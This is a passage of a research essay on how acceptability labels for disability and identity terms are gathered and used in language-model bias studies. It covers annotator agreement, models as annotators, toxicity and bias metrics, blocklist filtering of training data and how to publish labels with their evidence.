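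On one view, this gap hardly matters, because a group's preference for a term is itself the reason to use it. If the residents of a town vote to change its name, outsiders should use the new name and don't need to check whether the residents had good reasons. Names for groups may work the same way. There is no hidden fact about whether "autistic person" is the right term that autistic people could get wrong, so their preference largely determines the answer rather than just being evidence for it. The researchers who argue that autistic people's right to self-determination should decide the wording hold a view of this kind.

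This reply is largely right about ordinary choices between respectful terms. If people accept the premise about names, a good survey nearly settles what outsiders should write. That premise is a moral one that no annotator established, but few people would reject it.

The reply only helps if the annotators were asked what they want to be called, but in the studies described here they judged whether a sentence was hateful, harmful or ableist. A dyslexic man may dislike being called "dyslexic" without considering the word prejudiced, and someone else may think a word has a prejudiced history and still use it happily. Researchers therefore can't infer from ableism labels what people want to be called.

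Preferring a word is also different from wanting others to be told to use it. One participant with a hearing impairment told Smith, Chilton and Bragg to "stop trying to force people to use one set of 'acceptable' language". Someone could prefer the same words as the majority and still agree with this objection, and a survey of preferred terms would not show that.

Researchers sometimes also choose a label because of how it will be used. Rizvi and colleagues consider terms ableist if they rank autistic people by how well they function. But they often could not tell whether the person using such a term was autistic, and their annotators disagreed about these sentences. They classed the sentences as not ableist because a moderation system trained on the opposite label might censor an autistic person asking for advice. This was sensible, but they based the decision on the label's likely effect,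 which no one could have learned from the annotators' votes.

### Why agreement is not correctness

Annotators can also agree because something has pushed them towards the same answer. *TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023) presents TIDAL, a list of 15,123 English terms and variants for race, nationality, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and gender, but not disability. Contributors marked each term as neutral, pejorative or both, using dictionaries, other reference works and their own knowledge.

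The published totals imply that TIDAL marks 14,907 terms, almost 99% of its list, as only neutral, 92 as only pejorative and 124 as both. With only these two labels, it has no separate way to mark a word that members of a group merely dislike, or one that divides them, as "Latinx" does.

Klu and Sethi tested whether knowing the group and connotation of identity terms helps people judge if a comment is toxic, meaning rude or abusive enough to drive others out of a discussion. At least ten annotators rated each of 298 online comments. Some saw only the comment, some also saw which group its identity terms referred to, and some saw both the group and the connotation. Compared with showing only the comment, showing the group raised agreement by 9.96% and showing both raised it by 14.04%. These are relative increases, not percentage points.

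One explanation is that the annotators learned from the mark "pejorative". Someone who has never seen a particular ethnic insult may take it for an ordinary name, and the mark would correct that mistake. The other explanation is that they followed the mark without thinking much about the comment. If a woman writes that a stranger shouted a slur at her, and ten annotators answer "toxic" because they see "pejorative" beside the slur, they would agree perfectly but misjudge her complaint.

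Klu and Sethi raise this risk themselves, writing that connotations "might bias toxicity labels". They noticed that agreement on a separate question, whether a comment attacked someone's identity, was better when annotators saw only the group. Each kind of hint may therefore have influenced answers to the question it most resembled.

The ratings from people who saw connotations matched the unaided ratings better than did the ratings from people who saw only the group. This is some evidence that the connotations did not replace the annotators' own judgement. But about 85% of all the labels were "toxic", so any two sets of ratings would have matched fairly well. A better test would show some annotators deliberately wrong connotations. If their agreement rose just as much, they would probably be following the connotations they were shown.

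Suggestions from a language model can have a larger effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five annotators decided which labels applied to each quotation in a set. Without help, all five agreed 8% of the time. When GPT-4's suggested labels were already filled in, full agreement rose to 38%. In the experiments with GPT-4's suggestions, the final labels also matched the model's choices much more closely. The annotators found the suggestions helpful, and some may have been good, but five people who start from the same suggestion are not giving independent opinions. For the same reason, if researchers showed annotators the HolisticBias labels, they could not cite the annotators' agreement as support for those labels.

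Training can have a similar effect. The AUTALIC annotators who finished soon after their orientation agreed with the others more than slower annotators did. At the orientation, the annotators had learned to see autism as a natural form of human diversity and to be critical of treating it as a disease. Agreement may have faded as people forgot what they had learned, although slower annotators could also have differed in other ways. If the training was right, it made the labels more accurate as well as more consistent, but whether it was right cannot be determined from the agreement scores.

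Later annotators can sometimes find such errors. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, by Tang, Li and Wu (2026), discusses podcast clips of people who stutter, which annotators without clinical expertise had labelled. Researchers who stutter later checked 2,621 of the clips and changed the labels on more than a quarter of them, partly because the original annotators had mistaken ordinary pauses and fillers for stuttering. People who stutter and speech therapists still often hear the same clip differently, but they can replay it and discuss what the speaker was doing, whereas people who disagree about how to label "dyslexic" have no recording to check.

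### Models as annotators

Researchers could collect far more judgements if language models made them. Phutane and colleagues gave their 200 comments to four models as well as to people, and asked for the same ratings of ableism.

| Rater | Average for 175 ableist comments | Average for 25 other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled participants | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled participants | 6.19 | 2.25 |
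| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 |

On the ableist comments, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 had average ratings closer to those of disabled participants than non-disabled participants did. But raters with similar averages can still judge individual comments differently. One comment protested that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled participants gave it 1.33 for ableism, while Llama gave it 6.0 and Claude 6.6, presumably because the comment contained the slur.

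A model whose ratings match those of disabled Americans may not match those of disabled people elsewhere. In *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), four Western models rated comments as more ableist than disabled participants in India did, while four models developed for Indian languages underrated the harm. One participant found a comment encouraging, but the Western models scored it as much more harmful. Kim and colleagues likewise note that "handicapped" is a government term in French but offensive in English.

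Rizvi and colleagues tested four small models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on the AUTALIC sentences and found little agreement with the human annotators (average kappa 0.09). In a sample of sentences on which the annotators had agreed unanimously, Llama 3 labelled 42 as ableist that no annotator had, and 29 of these came from discussions among autistic people. In the 2026 study, most models also misinterpreted a question about whether "autism speak" used to be good. The autistic annotators recognised a reference to the organisation Autism Speaks, while one model interpreted the phrase as the way autistic people talk.

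Disabled people may prefer a model's explanations. In their second study, Smith, Chilton and Bragg showed 106 disabled participants two sets of annotations of the same story, one by GPT-4o and one that combined earlier participants' comments. The participants believed that both came from AI. They agreed with each set about 72% of the time, but 43.9% preferred the model's set overall and 23.4% preferred the human one. Many praised the model's clear and consistent style. The human set was at a disadvantage because it was assembled from many people's remarks.

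This kind of agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. One autistic participant at first saw nothing ableist in the story but came to agree with some of the objections after reading the notes. The participant may have recognised a real problem or been persuaded by mistaken objections. To find out what people think of a wording, researchers need to ask them before showing them a model's opinion.

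Most of these models are old, and current ones may predict disabled people's judgements much better. A model that did so reliably would be a cheap substitute for some surveys. Researchers would still need answers from the group to check the predictions, and would have to decide whether the model should predict the views of autistic adults, their parents or somebody else.

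## What the labels do to bias results, and how they can be used

Hutchinson and colleagues used their labels to calculate a bias result, so changing a label changes that result. HolisticBias includes labels but does not use them in its calculations. Outside research, developers have used cruder word lists to choose the text a model learns from, which affects people who don't read bias studies.

### How a label changes a toxicity result

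Hutchinson and colleagues tested how mentions of disability affect the toxicity scores that Perspective API gives to sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. They took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with each of their disability phrases, and subtracted the original sentence's score from the new one's. On average, recommended phrases raised the score by 0.007 and non-recommended phrases by 0.057.

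These averages come from ordinary sentences in which most of the words stayed the same, but the effect could be much larger in very short sentences. "I am a person" scored 0.08, "I am a blind person" 0.39 and "I am a deaf person" 0.44, so a website that held back every comment scoring above 0.4 would have held back the last of these.

The labels determined which average each phrase counted towards, and therefore how a reader would interpret a high score, but they did not change any individual score. Hutchinson and colleagues classed "a disabled person" as non-recommended, so a high score for it could look like an appropriate response to poor wording. The HolisticBias reviewers left "disabled" unmarked. Under their labels, the same score would be a fault, because the tool would be penalising people for mentioning disability in acceptable words.

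An example with invented scores shows how much one phrase can matter.

| Phrase | Rise in toxicity score | Original class | Class after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| a person with a disability | 0.01 | recommended | recommended |
| a blind person | 0.03 | recommended | recommended |
| a disabled person | 0.08 | non-recommended | **recommended** |
| a wheelchair-bound person | 0.06 | non-recommended | non-recommended |
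| a handicapped person | 0.10 | non-recommended | non-recommended |

With the original classes, the average penalty is 0.02 for the recommended phrases and 0.08 for the non-recommended ones, a gap of 0.06. After the move, the average for recommended phrases doubles to 0.04 and the other stays at 0.08, so the gap shrinks to 0.04 even though the tool has not changed.

Moving one phrase changes the gap less when the lists are longer. If each of the 22 recommended and 34 non-recommended phrases in the real study counted equally, moving a phrase that raised scores by 0.05 to the recommended list would narrow the gap only from 0.050 to 0.048, and moving one that raised them by 0.20 would narrow it to 0.037. But Hutchinson and colleagues also report each type of disability separately, and some of those classes contain very few phrases. "A person with a disability" is the only recommended phrase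 for disability in general, so if "a disabled person" were moved there, it would make up half of the new average.

A high toxicity score for a non-recommended phrase probably does not show proper sensitivity. A toxicity tool should react to the slurs among dispreferred terms, but a well-meant comment about "a person with sight problems" isn't rude, even if every style guide advises against the phrase. A tool that hides comments should not raise a comment's score just because it contains a dispreferred term.

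The detailed results also suggest that the software was not tracking acceptability. For sight and chronic illness, the recommended phrases raised toxicity scores slightly more than the non-recommended ones (0.04 against 0.03, and 0.03 against 0.01). People use "blind" in insults but hardly ever write "sight deficient", which may explain the result for sight. But each average covers only one or two phrases, so the differences may mean nothing. Hutchinson and colleagues also tried a Google tool that rates sentiment from -1 to +1, and in four of the twelve disability categories it rated the recommended phrases as more negative than the non-recommended ones. "A person with Down's syndrome" lowered the rating by 0.14, while an obsolete and offensive name for the same people lowered it by only 0.01.

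Judgements about wording can also affect a result through researchers' choice of which phrases to test. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested 21 models on everyday questions, each in a plain version and a version that mentioned a disability, for example by changing "children" to "children with vision impairments". Another model then rated the answers, and 49% of GPT-4o's answers to the disability versions scored at least 5% worse than its answers to the plain versions. Some of that difference is ordinary variation between answers. Because the test used only one wording for each of its nine types of disability, it also cannot show whether "blind children" would have produced better or worse answers. The HolisticBias reviewers marked the related term "vision-impaired" as dispreferred. Few other tests could fill the gap, since only 3 of 23 datasets for evaluating bias in language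 models focus on disability, according to Rizvi.

### Why the HolisticBias scores ignore the labels

Smith and colleagues define bias as any difference in a model's behaviour that depends on the identity term. Their two main measures treat every descriptor alike, whatever the reviewers thought of it.

Likelihood Bias is based on perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a sentence a lower probability. For each pair of descriptors on an axis, a statistical test checks whether sentences with one descriptor tend to have higher perplexity than sentences with the other. Likelihood Bias is the share of pairs that differ significantly. For GPT-2 and sentences beginning "I love", it was 75% on the ability axis and 38% on the nationality axis.

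The 64 ability terms form 2,016 pairs, 1,023 of which combine a dispreferred term with an unlabelled one. The measure treats a difference between "handicapped" and "disabled" the same as one between "blind" and "autistic". A model that gave "handicapped" a much lower probability than "disabled" would therefore score as more biased, even though many people would welcome that difference.

Full Gen Bias measures how much the tone of a model's replies varies with the descriptor. Smith and colleagues collected at least 240,000 replies from each chatbot. If a reply repeated the descriptor, they replaced it with "left-handed", so that the word itself would not affect the next step. A classifier then estimated the probability that the reply had each of 217 styles, such as "sympathetic" or "curious". The formula is

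FGB = (1/T) × Σₜ Σₛ Var over d of m(t, d, s)

where

m(t, d, s) = (1/N(t, d)) × Σᵢ p(t, d, i, s)

p(t, d, i, s) is the probability that reply i to template t with descriptor d has style s. N(t, d) is the number of such replies, so m is the average probability of that style. The variance measures how much this average differs between descriptors. Full Gen Bias adds the variances for all styles and averages the total over the T templates.

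Suppose there is one template and every reply is either sympathetic or matter-of-fact. A model is sympathetic in 10% of its replies to "disabled" and 30% of its replies to "handicapped". Both figures lie 0.1 from their mean of 0.2, so the variance is 0.01. The matter-of-fact replies (90% and 70%) add another 0.01, so Full Gen Bias is 0.02. The model would get a perfect score of zero if it were sympathetic at the same rate for both terms, whether that rate was 20% or 90%.

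To bring the measure to zero, developers would have to make a model answer prompts containing "handicapped" and prompts containing "disabled" in the same mix of styles. That seems a reasonable aim for these two words, because people who use either one need the same help. "I think handicapped dads are the worst" deserves a cooler reply than a request for help, but the hostility is in the template, so the version with "disabled" deserves the same cooler reply. The model can still write "disabled" in its answer without commenting on the user's word.

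Identical treatment is harder to defend for words that describe different situations. Smith and colleagues concede that their method does not consider whether some terms deserve a particular style, and suggest that sympathy may be less controversial for someone who is unemployed or going through a divorce. A single score combines differences between situations with differences between words for the same thing, but researchers could separate the two. Suppose a model gives sympathetic replies to these descriptors at the following invented rates.

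| Descriptor | Sympathetic replies | Average for the situation |
|---|---|---|
| disabled | 10% | 20% |
| handicapped | 30% | 20% |
| unemployed | 50% | 60% |
| laid-off | 70% | 60% |

The variance across all four descriptors is 0.05, of which 0.04 comes from the difference between the two situations and 0.01 from the difference between words for the same situation. Developers could try to remove the difference between words entirely while debating how much of the difference between situations is justified. This requires someone to decide which words are synonyms, but not which are acceptable.

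Smith and colleagues reduced total bias, measured as Full Gen Bias, by training chatbots to recognise and avoid replies typical of a particular descriptor. For the larger version of BlenderBot 2.0, the total fell by 24%, and the part due to sympathy fell by more than half. But the part due to hateful styles rose, and the share of replies that a classifier judged offensive went from 13.0% to 14.2%. The researchers presented the technique as a demonstration that needed more research.

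The later score by Esiobu and colleagues, which counts the groups that a model treats worse than its background rate, does not use the labels either. It treats each word as a separate group, so a group with several names is counted several times. "Neurodivergent", "neurodiverse" and "neuroatypical" could give three results about largely the same people, while a group with one accepted name gives only one.

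### Word lists that remove training text

A blocklist is a set of forbidden words, and a developer may discard any document that contains one. It is in effect a list of labels that apply no matter who uses the word or in what sentence.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited the blocklist used to filter C4, a huge collection of web pages for training language models. The blocklist was originally written to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions. Using software to estimate each page's dialect, Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be filtered out than mentions of race or ethnicity. In a small sample of the removed pages, 22% of those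 that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, including some about same-sex marriage.

Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists to filter web data. Many developers have since turned to classifiers, which score a whole passage but can produce the same pattern. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined a filter that uses the model CLIP to select captioned images. It searched for the same kinds of identity words that Dodge and colleagues had searched for, and found that the filter excluded captions with LGBTQ+ terms at higher rates. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested seven ways of filtering training text and found that they systematically disadvantaged women.

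The most recent of these audits, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested four filters that remove text before training and three guardrails, which are models that block unsafe prompts or answers, on sentences from the web. The C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list made up mainly of racist and misogynist slurs flagged slightly fewer transgender mentions (3.5%) than cisgender mentions (5.7%), because it contains no vocabulary about trans people. All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, flagged 38.1% of them and 21.5% of cisgender mentions.

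These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they do not show what share of all writing about trans people a filter would remove. The team also asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged, including a review that praised the character of "a blonde baby dyke". Their answers are good evidence that the systems remove harmless text, but they don't reliably show how often, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed and two students cannot represent the groups concerned.

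Using the same tool to filter training text and to test models can hide the damage done by the filtering. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective (*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, 2026). In 29 of them, researchers used it to filter training data, and in 61, to evaluate language models. If Perspective wrongly removes text by gay writers, a model learns less from them, and a test that relies on Perspective will not reveal the loss. Acceptability labels could cause the same problem if a developer removed every page containing "handicapped" and then tested the model only with approved terms.

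### Models that reword what people write

A writing assistant can apply a label more directly, by replacing a person's own term. The closest studies prompted models to rewrite or correct text, so they don't show how often models replace such terms without being asked.

Rizvi and colleagues told ten models, each with at most 20 billion parameters, to rewrite Reddit sentences about autism twice, once in the voice of an autistic person and once in the voice of a neurotypical person, while keeping the meaning. They could compare 13,274 pairs of rewrites from seven of the models. The autistic versions shared slightly fewer words with the originals than the neurotypical versions did, but both preserved the meaning about equally well. Both versions were more positive than the originals, by about 0.3 on a scale from -1 to +1. One model, Mistral NeMo, often returned a heading with no sentence under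 it for the autistic version. The study did not track identity terms.

The experiment by Smith, Chilton and Bragg did include a correction to an identity term, but people made it. One of the stories by GPT-4o introduced "Emma, a talented software engineer with autism". An annotation combining disabled participants' comments objected to the person-first wording because it did not match the autistic community's preference. That is a fair summary of the surveys, and Emma is fictional, so she has no preference of her own. If a tool made the same correction to a real engineer's profile of herself, it would replace the wording she chose with the wording other people prefer.

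The researchers first gave GPT-4o published guidance on ableist language, but its annotations were often inconsistent and too critical. They got better results by simply asking it to find ableist phrases, explain them and suggest alternatives. A more recent model might apply guidance with better judgement, but a developer who adds a list of dispreferred terms to a model's instructions should still check whether the model starts to object to harmless sentences.

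A person's stated preference should override any label, so an assistant can use "dyslexic" in its reply to a user who describes himself that way. If a user writes about his "handicapped brother", the assistant can usually write "your brother", which avoids both adopting the term and correcting it. If a user wants an article to follow a newspaper's style guide, the assistant should make the corrections and name the guide. The choice is harder when a user asks only for better grammar in a text about other people. The assistant could briefly note that some readers object to a term and leave the change to the user, which would respect both the writer and the people described.

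### How to publish a label with its evidence

Labels can still be useful if they come with enough information for others to judge them. The survey of American autistic adults by Taboas and colleagues provides most of this information for an entry on "with autism".

| Information | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording and alternative | person-first terms, compared with identity-first terms |
| Who judged | 299 autistic adults |
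| Where and when | United States, published in 2023 |
| Question | how they prefer to identify themselves |
| Answers | 13% person-first, 87% identity-first |
| Not covered | what they want doctors, journalists or strangers to say |

A term could be labelled "rejected by most autistic adults in a US survey, 2023". This is longer than "dispreferred", but a British researcher would see that the label might not apply in Britain.

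Even when a project needs one label per term, each term's entry should include the spread of answers. Smith, Chilton and Bragg published all their annotations and tagged the ones they had left out of the combined version, so other researchers can restore a minority's objections. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to report how much people agree, and to record systematic disagreements between groups of annotators instead of averaging them.

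Terms that nobody reviewed need their own status, because counting them together with reviewed terms changes even simple statistics. Dispreferred terms make up 31% of the terms that HolisticBias reviewers examined but only 7% of the whole list.

Researchers whose results depend on labels should also repeat the calculation with disputed terms moved or removed. In the invented toxicity example, the gap was 0.06 with "a disabled person" in the non-recommended class, 0.04 with it in the recommended class, and 0.06 with it left out. A researcher could report that non-recommended phrases scored higher in every version, by 0.04 to 0.06. HolisticBias and Hutchinson and colleagues conflict on three phrases, and each phrase can go in either class or be left out, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. A computer can calculate them all in moments without running the model again.

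That works only if the researchers have kept the score for each phrase. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will shut down after 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to score new phrases with it. Earlier results were already hard to repeat because Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that owns Perspective, retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which a later version classed 49% fewer prompts in a standard dataset as toxic. They have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can at least study the old results.

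### Costs and misuse

Paying people to judge words would not cost much. Smith, Chilton and Bragg paid $4.50 for a 15-minute survey, or $18 an hour. At that rate, a hundred judgements on each of the 594 HolisticBias terms would cost about $3,000 if each judgement took ten seconds and about $18,000 if each took a minute, before the recruitment company's fees.

Finding the right people would be much harder. Online panels have plenty of members with anxiety but few with aphasia, and people with intellectual disabilities may need an interviewer and a differently worded question. The work would also have to continue, since preferences change and differ between countries. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a measuring tool usually needs maintenance long after its research grant ends.

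Detailed records can also expose the people who supplied them. An entry that listed one deafblind reviewer from a small town would identify that person to many neighbours. Dataset makers can combine small categories or withhold them, but researchers then learn less from the entry about the groups they know least about.

A more serious objection is that people will treat the labels as verdicts anyway. Jigsaw published guidance on how to interpret Perspective's scores, yet researchers often picked a cut-off such as 0.7, sometimes without reporting it, and treated everything above it as toxic. Alibaba's guardrail Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text whose safety depends on context or policy. Stranisci and colleagues counted "controversial" text as "unsafe" in their main analysis, though they also reported results for the three labels separately. The Swiss court study translated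 HolisticBias's dispreferred terms and used them to look for bias, despite the warning on the dataset.

Withholding labels would not solve this problem, because people who need a list will find or make one. The makers of C4 used a list from a search engine, which had even less to do with their purpose. Dataset makers can make misuse less convenient by putting the counts, the question and the date in the data file instead of a one-word label. Anyone who wanted to call a term "dispreferred" would then have to choose a cut-off, and reviewers could ask them to justify it. A careless developer could still turn the file into a blocklist, so dataset makers should also warn plainly in the documentation that the judgements concern how to describe people and are not a reason to delete what someone has written.
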